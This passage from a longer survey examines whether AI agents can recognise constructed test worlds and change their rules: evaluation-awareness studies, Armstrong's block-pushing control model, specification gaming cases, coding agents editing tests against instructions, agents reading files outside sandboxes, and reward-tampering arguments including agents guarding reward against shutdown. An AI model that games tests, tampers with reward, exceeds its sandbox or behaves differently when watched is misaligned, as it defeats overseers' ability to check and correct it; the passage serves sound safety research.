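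*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines how much physics an AI could learn from video of an apple. Two frames of a turning apple might suggest solid objects in three dimensions, and a third might suggest acceleration. Later frames quickly become less informative, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. More frames would not show that masses attract each other, because two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The footage would also fit a world where the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or a room inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation needs an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. The evidence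 that favoured Einstein over Newton came from the orbit of Mercury and from starlight passing close to the Sun.

Yudkowsky and titotal partly address different questions. Yudkowsky claimed that general relativity would be among the agent's hypotheses, while titotal asks whether the agent could establish it well enough to use it. The second question matters more for containment, because an agent can make little use of a theory it can't distinguish from countless others.

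Near the end of the article, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer graphics projects, not photographs. The projects' code contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could have deduced either theory from the pictures. This supports Cannell's case by showing that a constructed world need not contain any trace of the outer world's physics. But an agent could change its world's rules without understanding that physics. It would need to know something about the simulator, and computer-generated pictures carry evidence about the program that produced them.

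### Models that have read about tests

Cannell's argument assumes an agent that learns only from its world. Today's language models learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, including discussions of *The Matrix*, manuals for simulation software and papers on testing AI, so the strategy of ignorance doesn't fit them. A developer who puts such a model in a constructed world can only hope that it won't recognise that particular world as constructed. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness".

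Keeping a model from recognising that its situation is constructed became a practical problem in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was in a test, and it wrote to its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Fortune, 2025). In October that year, Anthropic withheld the full results of a test that used invented situations to tempt a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic explained that the model often wrote that it was in a test, and that Anthropic expected it had also recognised many cases without writing so (Willison, 2025). The company therefore did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

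The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall, and the best result on transcripts of agents using tools was 0.95. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the overall figure was still below a simple human baseline.

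Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They used 20 questions, four of them from the 2025 study. Some were direct and others indirect, such as whether anyone would suffer if the answer were subtly wrong. For each of 12 models, they picked the set of up to five questions that drew out the most awareness. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial model families. The 0.89 isn't directly comparable with the 0.83 from 2025, because the transcripts and questions changed.

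These scores partly reflect things unrelated to testing. Li and colleagues found that every judge rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and that which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. They treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, since a model that can't sort test transcripts from real ones when asked probably won't do so by itself. The limit holds only if models answer honestly, which nobody had tested.

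The model's starting odds matter as well as its skill. In the 2026 study *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, models told outright that they were talking to real users still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%, and wording in the style of an AI researcher raised it by another 13% to 27%. Suppose such a model then meets a clue that is ten times as common in tests as in real work. By Bayes' rule, a starting probability of 15% becomes 64%, and 55% becomes 92%. A model that began at one in a thousand would reach only 1%. Making a world more realistic weakens the clue but doesn't change the starting odds, which Cannell wanted to change.

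### What a model notices and what it writes

Testers often look for evaluation awareness in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this misses whatever the model does not write. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what six open models wrote with their internal activity, which anyone can inspect in such models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair introducing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The average difference in internal activity between the two gave them a direction along which they could place any new prompt. At the best layer of every model, this direction separated real chats from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet a second model that read the outputs found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them.

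The two measures did not pick out the same prompts either. The correlation between them never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models its peak was no higher than for a direction chosen at random. Real chats and benchmark questions differ in many ways, so the direction may partly track the style of the prompt. But Heidari and colleagues report that when they pushed the activity of four models towards the "evaluator" side, three of the models wrote about being in a test more often. This suggests that the direction is at least somewhat related to evaluation awareness.

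In one family of models, the signal was already present after the first stage of training, in which a model only learns to predict text, and it grew stronger when developers trained the model to follow instructions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models from seven families, also finds that instruction training matters more than size. A developer who wanted to apply Cannell's idea to a language model would therefore probably have to start with the text it first learns from. Removing everything about computers, simulations and tests from that text would leave a model of little use for programming.

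For commercial models, the evidence comes mostly from what they write. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures for Astra, the company's most capable public model at its release that September. Some come from tests for deception and sabotage by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Others come from simulated coding work inside OpenAI, built with the deployment-simulation method described in the previous section.

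| Where researchers looked | Share with written signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, Astra, same effort | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding work, Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding sessions, several models | 0.76% |

Models suspected a test much less often in the realistic simulation than in Apollo's scenarios. The last row shows that models sometimes suspect a test during real work too. Because those sessions came from several models, the gap between 0.76% and 9.6% can't be attributed to the simulation alone. OpenAI gives more weight to the head-to-head realism test described earlier, in which a judge model mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time.

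If an agent rarely writes that it suspects a test, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't suspect one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a language model writes that it is being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use, and finds the rates about the same except in one test of resistance to manipulative prompts. The report adds that a model may be aware of a test without writing so. Researchers can sometimes check for this by analysing a model's internal activity. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, such an analysis found signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite.

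### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without behaving any differently. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model recognises the test and see if its behaviour changes. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments of this kind on covert rule-breaking. Models that reasoned explicitly about being in a test took fewer covert actions, and removing that reasoning could make covert actions more frequent. Some of the good behaviour in those tests therefore depended on the models recognising that they were being tested.

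OpenAI's simulation suggests a smaller effect. On 54,218 matched tasks, its monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed written signs of awareness, the reduction was about 57%. Written suspicion therefore doesn't explain Astra's lower rate, though suspicion that Astra didn't write down still could. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra showed so much awareness and Apollo had only three days of access.

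Recognition can also make a model behave worse, because it may see no harm in attacking an imaginary victim. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by submitting malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the network might be a simulation, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. The institute had not established whether Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were simulated. If so, the 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets. The institute also noted that other companies'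 models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their limits in real incidents. The best documented of these happened during a test in July 2026.

A model that recognises a test may still be far from knowing how to alter it. It can be sure that a company's files are fake and have no idea which program produced them. But language models that write software have also read about operating systems, test programs and common security flaws, so they may already know about the kind of software that runs their world. Cannell's villager would have to discover this from the inside.

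## How agents change the rules from inside

An agent can change how its world behaves without knowing that the world is constructed. The simplest worked example is Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015). The investor Jaan Tallinn had suggested a model that people could analyse without loaded words such as "autonomy" and "consciousness".

In Armstrong's model, a robot pushes blocks around a board with a hole in one corner. Its designers want exactly one block in the hole. A camera points along the bottom row, and a simple controller switches the robot off as soon as the camera shows a block in the hole. After that, the robot receives a reward of at most 1, minus a tiny penalty $\varepsilon$ for every step it took.

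The designers expected a noisy setting, so each block in the hole has only a 0.99 chance of earning the reward. With $n$ blocks in the hole, the chance of getting it is

$$1 - 0.01^n$$

which is 0.99 for one block, 0.9999 for two and 0.999999999999 for six. The robot therefore gains slightly from every extra block, but the controller should switch it off after the first.

The robot gets around this by pushing a block into the bottom row, where it hides the hole from the camera. The robot then pushes the other blocks into the hole, followed by the one blocking the view. The camera then detects a block in the hole, and the controller switches the robot off. Every move is an ordinary push that the world allows. The reward rule stays the same, but the switch-off rule has no effect while the block is in the way.

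*DQN agent in toy control problem*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, turns the model into a working program. It starts from this board, where R is the robot, B a block and H the hole:

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  R
.  .  .  B  .  .  B
.  B  .  .  B  .  .
.  .  B  .  .  B  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  H
```

The robot can put the right-hand block in the hole by moving down three times. To hide the hole first, it can go one square left and three down, which pushes a block into the bottom row. It can then walk back, push the right-hand block in, and push the hiding block in after it, for a total of 15 moves. Under Armstrong's reward rule, the 12 extra moves gain 0.0099, so this route is better only if the penalty per move is less than about 0.0008. The sixth block adds less than a ten-billionth, so getting all six in is worthwhile only if the penalty is almost zero. Whether an agent misbehaves in such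 models can depend on these numbers. A commenter on *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version*, Armstrong's later page about the same world, recalled trying to make one demo misbehave and finding that its best policy was the intended one.

Gwern's program makes the incentive much larger. Each block that reaches the hole earns one point with probability 0.8, and moves carry no penalty, so an honest run is worth 0.8 points on average and a run with all six blocks is worth 4.8. The agent uses a form of Q-learning in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates. It learned to get a block into the hole within 3,000 actions, and by 30,000 it seemed to be pushing a block into the bottom row first. *AI Risk Demos*, on the same site, gives the learning time as perhaps 100,000 trials. Both figures are rough impressions. Like the robot in the stop-button experiment, this agent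 has no concept of the device it is disabling.

An agent can also reach this result by planning. For the animated version, Armstrong calculated the robot's best policy at different planning depths, roughly how many steps ahead it can predict the consequences of a move. At depth 6 it gets one block into the hole and the controller switches it off, as the designers want. At depth 17 it starts to block the camera and push in two blocks, and at depth 20 it pushes in all of them by the most efficient route. Its reward is the same at all three depths. A designer who had tested the robot only at depth 6 would have seen nothing wrong.

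Gwern adds that a planner with a good model of the board could find the bad policy without ever trying it. A trial-and-error learner would have to stumble on the policy many times before adopting it. Operators waiting for a planner's clumsy first attempt would get no warning.

### Lawful acts in worlds built for other purposes

Armstrong built his world to make a point, but agents have also found permitted ways to change the rules of worlds that researchers were using for other purposes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, including 16 newly documented ones told by the researchers involved.

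In 2024 Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The Oracle lives between the fourth and ninth levels. The reward code recorded a success 40% of the time, far more often than with any earlier method, but the agent had never left the first level. It hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mold. Eating one makes the player hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the reward code counted this as a success because it checked only the symbol on the screen.

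This closely resembles the bucket in the tomato garden, except that nobody designed it as a trap. Eating the mold is a legal move, and its normal effect breaks the connection between the Oracle and the reward. Earlier algorithms had not found this move. The researchers suspected that their algorithm found it because a language model's estimates of progress in the game guided exploration, which exposed the agent to rarer parts of the rules.

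### Badly chosen scores and badly built worlds

Many well-known stories of this kind involve no rule change. Dharna and colleagues distinguish agents that exploit a badly chosen score from agents that exploit weaknesses in the world, and two cases from the combat game StarCraft II show the difference.

In the first, the designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units. Some enemies had shields that recovered over time, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing the fight. The world worked as intended, but the designers' reward was higher for prolonging a battle than for winning it.

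In other experiments, the agents learned to run outside the area in which the training software controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle competently, so the reward rose as the designers had hoped and the agents seemed to be winning. Winning was the right goal, but the agents had changed who was playing. The designers fixed this by rewriting what happened at the edge of that area. Dharna and colleagues note that if the designers had instead penalised the agents for crossing it, the same behaviour would count as exploiting the score, so the line between the two groups depends partly on which repair one has in mind.

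In a well-known example from 2020, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described agents that exploited flaws in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Two teams played among movable walls, blocks and ramps. In early versions the playing field had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The designers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the field. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the software let an agent push itself along even when it was off the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the game.

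The running away exploited an oversight in the layout, and no physical rule failed. The ramp is a much clearer rule change, because the designers meant walls to be solid and the hiders found a situation in which they were not. Through play, the agents found inputs for which the simulator's code stops resembling the physics it is meant to simulate, but they never changed the code itself.

Model-generated worlds have the same sort of flaws, which may be harder to list because no programmer wrote the rules. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation, where it had to avoid fireballs. In some runs the agent moved in ways that kept the monsters from ever shooting, and it could make fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game. It could do this partly because its input included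 the network's hidden states, which gave it access to the simulated world's memory as well as what a player would see.

### Reaching the people and the machine

An agent's reward sometimes depends on the judgment of a person watching it. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked closer to success. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Like Armstrong's robot, it used an ordinary movement to exploit a camera's position, but it misled a human judge. The team added visual cues that made depth easier to see.

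One case in the collection used no simulator. Bird and Layzell reported in 2002 that they had used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to configure a physical circuit to produce a steady signal. They had deliberately left out the component that normally keeps time. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but they found that it was working as a radio receiver. Its wiring acted as an aerial, and it was amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The algorithm had no information about the laboratory, but it could use anything that affected the score, including equipment that nobody had thought of as part of the experiment.

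### Language models and their tests

A language model that works as a coding agent edits files, and the tests that decide whether it has succeeded are files too.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was an early test of whether small forms of cheating could lead a model to tamper with its own reward. Researchers trained a model in a series of settings that each rewarded something worse than the last. The first rewarded it for echoing users' political views, and a later one for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. At the end, the model could see a version of its own training code and could edit the part that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, although nobody had trained it to. In seven of those trials it also tried to hide the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials,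 compared with about 137 cases expected at the first model's rate.

Training the model to be harmless did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training away its flattery reduced tampering substantially but did not stop it. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was artificial. The researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and given it a private space to plan. They showed that a model could progress from flattery to tampering, but made no claim about the models people were using at the time.

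Later studies tested commercial models on more ordinary work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in standard programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. It told models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks in large programs, but 2.9% of a similar set of short, self-contained problems.

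Those percentages combine two kinds of behaviour. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes tampering with whatever judges the answer, such as tests or expected outputs, from writing code that fits only the tests the agent can see. Only tampering changes a rule. Fitting code to visible tests is closer to circling for points in a boat race, which exploits the rules as they are. In the set where GPT-5 reached 76%, OpenAI's models cheated mostly by writing code to fit particular tests, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. In a second set, where the altered tests contradicted each other, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated in 50% of tasks, and well over three quarters of the Claude models' cheating was editing tests. That suggests Opus 4.1 altered the tests in roughly two tasks out of five, against an explicit instruction.

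Instructions can make a very large difference, though not for every model or task. The strictest instructions told models to stop and report a faulty test instead of working around it. Zhong and colleagues also gave models a way to end the task and ask for a human. The table shows the results of both changes on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Model and task | What changed | Cheating before | Cheating after |
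|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short problems | Loose to strictest instructions | 92% | 1% |
| o3, short problems | Loose to strictest instructions | Over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, large programs | Looser to strict instructions | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, large programs | Looser to strict instructions | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-5, large programs | Option to stop and ask for a human | 54% | 9% |
| o3, large programs | Option to stop and ask for a human | 49% | 12% |

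The option to stop reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only worked better for that model, because it cheated mainly by editing them. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero for all the models, but they also did worse on honest versions of the tasks.

Newer models cheat less on some tests of this kind. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of impossible coding problems and Claude Mythos Preview on 37.5%. When the models were instructed not to cheat, the rates fell to 37.5% and 20.0%, respectively.

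Training seems to be one cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming. Every leading model took unintended high-scoring actions in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models from 2025 least often. The paper also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason through problems. The rate of these actions was higher after training in every pair, by 32% to 170%. On average it roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. Most of the behaviour was gaming a score, such as recording an invalid sale to reach a quota. In one setting, which is closer to a rule change, a customer-service agent could influence which ratings reached the company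 by withholding the rating link from angry customers.

Language models also learn from experience within a single session. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played series of text games that contained a deliberate loophole. Three of them used it, often only after winning and losing several games, and once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. The other two never used it in this setup.

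Developers can also reward such habits by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that some computer-use training environments had unintentionally rewarded the model for guessing login details. Related cheating then appeared in environments it had not trained on. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs. The model's rate of successful cheating in training was still at or near the lowest of any recent Claude model.

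### How much the agents knew about the outer world

These cases strongly support the claim that an agent trained to raise a score will use a rule change that raises it, if the agent comes across one. They are weaker evidence of how often that happens. *AI Finds A Way* collects surprising results but does not count the experiments in which nothing surprising occurred. *ImpossibleBench* gives rates, but only for tasks that nobody could pass honestly, and a coding agent seldom faces such a task in ordinary work.

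These examples are weaker evidence that agents work out what underlies their world and plan to alter it. The NetHack player, the StarCraft teams and the hide-and-seek agents all found their tricks by trial and error, and the effects stayed inside the computer. None of them needed to represent a simulator or a designer, just as the evolved circuit arose without a theory of radio.

Language models are different because they can reason about a scorer they haven't seen. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos 5.1's training, counting only cases in which the prompt had not mentioned a grader. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model mentioned one in most of the longer coding episodes. Anthropic does not think the model was exploiting the grader in most of these cases, but reasoning about how its work will be graded is already reasoning about part of the outer world. Knowledge of the scorer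 did affect behaviour in an example from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise an article, but the file was empty. It read the scoring code, saw that the code checked only the format, and invented a summary.

A few agents have also reached beyond the environment their testers built. An outside partner of Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. The model used them to complete its task, changed nothing, and did not hide what it had done, and Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The July 2026 incident was much more serious. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models taking cybersecurity tests broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI attributed this to the models' attempts to complete the tests, and found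 evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. By that account, the models acted on the outside world to get a result inside the test, which is the main concern for anyone relying on a constructed world.

OpenAI then built an evaluation, based partly on the incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. However, Astra sometimes attacked outside targets in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network.

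## Why more reward can lie outside the intended frame

Armstrong's block-pushing robot, the NetHack player and the coding agents that edited their tests all scored higher by changing a rule than by doing the task as intended. Whether a given world rewards such a change depends on how much reward the task gives, what the agent must use or give up to make the change, how likely the change is to succeed, and what happens to the agent if it fails.

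### A maximum over a larger set

Let $\Pi_{\text{in}}$ be the set of policies that stay within the intended frame, and let $\Pi_{\text{all}}$ be every policy the machine allows, including those that change a rule. The larger set contains all the intended policies, and each is worth the same as before. It follows that

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{all}}} V^{\pi} \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{in}}} V^{\pi}$$

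because the best intended policy is still available. The two sides differ only if at least one of the added policies is worth more than every intended policy. So it is always true that extra options leave the best achievable reward no worse, but whether they make it better depends on the world.

In the tomato garden, the agent can earn more reward by going to the bucket than by watering the plants. With the ten plants and the discount of $\gamma = 0.99$ used earlier, the 3% chance of drying means that at most 9.7 plants can be wet on average after the first step, however well the agent waters them. A policy that avoids the bucket can be worth at most $10 + 9.7 \times 99$, or about 970. If the bucket is five steps away, walking to it and staying there is worth about 997. If the plants never dried, standing still would earn the maximum of 1,000, and the bucket could add nothing.

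Both sides of the inequality must describe the same machine. If operators worried about tampering paused every run for an inspection, even the best policy on the real machine could earn less than was possible under the designers' original plan. The inequality also concerns the best possible policy, which the agent may never find. In the stop-button experiment, one agent failed to find 187 available points in 10,000 trials.

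### When an attempt pays

Suppose a task gives a reward of 0.8 per step and the agent counts reward equally over $T$ steps, so doing the task throughout yields $0.8T$. The agent can instead try to change a rule, which takes 100 steps during which it receives no reward. The attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the agent then receives 1 per step for the rest of the run.

If failure is harmless, the agent simply goes back to work, and the attempt pays when

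$$(T-100)\,[\,p + 0.8(1-p)\,] > 0.8T, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{400}{T-100}$$

If failure leads the operators to shut the agent down, it earns nothing afterwards, and the attempt pays when

$$p\,(T-100) > 0.8T, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{0.8T}{T-100}$$

Suppose a task gives a reward of $r$ per step, a successful change gives $R > r$, and an attempt takes $c$ steps. The two thresholds are then $\frac{cr}{(R-r)(T-c)}$ and $\frac{rT}{R(T-c)}$. The table shows how much they vary.

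| Situation | Chance of success needed over 1,000 steps | Over a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is harmless | 0.444 | 0.0004 |
| Failure means shutdown | 0.889 | 0.80 |
| The task already pays 1 | Never pays | Never pays |
| Success pays 1,000 per step, failure means shutdown | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |

The effect of a long horizon differs greatly between the first two rows. If failure wastes only the 100 steps, an agent with a long enough horizon should make the attempt even when success is very unlikely. But the threshold never falls below $r/R$, here 0.8, if failure means shutdown, because a longer run also increases the reward the agent would lose. With a horizon of 500 steps or fewer, the attempt doesn't increase total reward in either case, even if success is certain.

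In the last row, the agent can write any number into the place where its reward is stored, so a chance of less than one in a thousand is enough to justify risking shutdown. In this example, whether the reward has a ceiling matters far more than how long the run lasts. An agent that already receives the maximum reward has no reason to tamper, but it also has no reason to improve, and few useful tasks can give the maximum at every step.

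These sums assume that the agent knows the odds and wants the number that arrives, whatever produced it.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of idealised agent would interfere with their own inputs. They modelled the opportunity as a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent. The inner world produces an observation $o^e_t$, the box applies a function $d_t$ to it, and the agent receives

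$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes the program $d_t$. The box starts by passing everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau gave the box to four idealised agents modelled on AIXI. The four differ in what they value and how they weigh the future.

The reinforcement-learning agent finds its reward, a number between 0 and 1, inside each observation. It programs the box to replace that number with 1. Suppose it gives probability $P$ to the box being real and expects an average reward $\bar r$ without it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since it earns 1 if the box exists. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get the maximum in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

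$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With $\bar r = 0.8$, as in the example above, that is about 0.83. The bound is deliberately conservative, so an agent might well start earlier.

A goal-seeking agent gets one unit of value for reaching a goal, and the value halves with every step it takes. But the agent judges success only by what it observes, so it can program the box to show the goal as achieved. If the real goal takes 20 steps and a convincing fake takes 3, then under Ring and Orseau's formula the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-20}$, or one in 131,072.

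The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it sets the box to produce something simple and predictable, and stops seeing the world. The goal-seeking agent blinds itself in the same way. The reinforcement-learning agent keeps full use of its senses, because it can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of the observation intact.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. It values ruling out as many candidate environments as possible, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box from a signal it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows its true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI. But it would be an awkward choice for a constructed world, because it would have reason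 to investigate the simulator and everything beneath it, which it has not yet learned about.

Ring and Orseau then put the agent's own code in the world, where other things can alter it. They compared the earlier agents with a "survival agent", which values only keeping its original code. In a simplified case, where the code can change only into a useless program that receives no reward, the reinforcement-learning agent and the survival agent have the same best policy. The reinforcement-learning agent can set its reward to 1 for as long as its code is unchanged, so it only needs to protect that code and watches the world only for threats. Ring and Orseau present most of this as "statements" and "arguments" and do not claim to have proved general theorems.

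### The box and the camera

The delusion box gives the agent a control that only alters the agent's inputs. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) asked why an agent without such an obvious control would come to want one. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The box removes the difficulty of specifying what people want, so any remaining failure must have another cause.

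The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. Its reward might equal the number on the box, or it might equal the number the camera records. Cohen calls these hypotheses the distal and proximal models, because the camera is closer to the agent's own machinery than the box is. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are always equal. Every reward the agent has received then fits both hypotheses equally well, and more experience of this kind cannot change the odds it assigns to them.

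In this world, unlike the correctly built lamp worlds, the agent can run an experiment that separates the hypotheses. It can hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.3. The agent will receive 0.3 if reward follows the box and 1 if reward follows the camera. It receives 1, so from then on its best plan is to control what the camera sees, and the state of the world matters only as a means to that.

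Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". People send a high reward to tell the agent that something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward is itself what satisfied them. No observation can refute that conclusion, because every observation reaches the agent through the same channel.

The designers might try to teach the agent the difference by putting paper in front of the camera during training and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview about the paper, Cohen replied that the agent can amend the proximal model so that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. The amended model is a little more complicated but fits the evidence as well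 as before. Cohen thought that enough such complications might make an agent dismiss the proximal model, and he wanted researchers to test whether they would.

### What the argument assumes

Cohen set out six assumptions in the interview and, for most of them, described circumstances in which they would not hold.

| What Cohen expects of a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it may not hold |
|---|---|
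| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine can handle |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and knows when information is worth its cost | Agents built to plan differently, one of which Cohen has designed |
| It does not begin by treating the distal model as vastly more plausible | An agent that only plays chess |
| It can test the two models cheaply | Agents that count only the next few rewards |
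| Some course of action open to it would secure its reward against interference | Agents whose actions cannot reach beyond a sealed room |
| It can beat less capable opponents who try to stop it | Agents not much more capable than people |

The formula for harmless failure shows how the second, third and fourth rows work together. Suppose the paper test takes 10 steps without reward, the task earns 0.8 per step, and the agent can earn 1 per step after the test if the proximal model is correct. The test is worth running if the agent gives the proximal model a probability above $40/(T-10)$, which is about 0.4% over 10,000 steps. An agent that gave it one chance in a billion would need a horizon of about 40 billion steps for the test to be worth running.

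Cohen's chess example shows how such lopsided odds might arise. The hypothesis "I am rewarded for winning at chess" is very simple. The alternative requires a planet, a computer on it that simulates the game, and some way of influencing that computer by moving pawns, so a rational player would not use a move to test it. But an agent whose work requires a detailed understanding of cameras and computers already has most of what it needs to represent the proximal model, so the extra complexity is small.

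Cannell's simboxes might keep an agent close to the chess player's position, at least with respect to the simulator running its world, because the agent has never heard of computation. A language model that has read about reward functions and test scripts is much further from that position.

### Why the agent would not stop at the camera

A piece of paper in front of the camera earns full reward only until somebody removes it. An agent that counts reward far into the future would therefore also try to stop anyone from removing it. In a 2022 summary for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter wrote that such an agent would keep using energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans". This could be catastrophic for people, who need some of that energy to grow food.

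An agent may go to such lengths for even a tiny improvement because the reward its designers chose has no term for having taken enough precautions. Suppose it is already set to receive the maximum reward of one point per step for the next million steps, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing all of it. Cutting that risk to one in ten million raises its expected total by only 0.9 points. But if the agent is already receiving the maximum at every step, no other use of the energy would raise the total more.

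The interviewers asked whether an agent this capable would find it easier to alter the memory that stores its reward and leave the rest of the world alone. Cohen answered that the operators would switch the agent off if they noticed, so an agent with a long horizon would also have to secure the computer. For the same reason, Cohen does not expect a rational agent to make small, visible attempts at tampering if it believes it would lose its reward when caught. This is consistent with the shutdown row of the table, where an attempt with a 10% chance of success is not worth making at any horizon if the reward cannot exceed 1.

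Designers might use other AI agents as guards. Cohen objects that guards trained by reward would have the same incentive as the AI they guard. A more capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have little reason to refuse. This objection depends on the guards also satisfying the assumptions about hypotheses and planning. It does not apply to a simple program that cuts the power when a sensor trips, because such a program does not seek reward.

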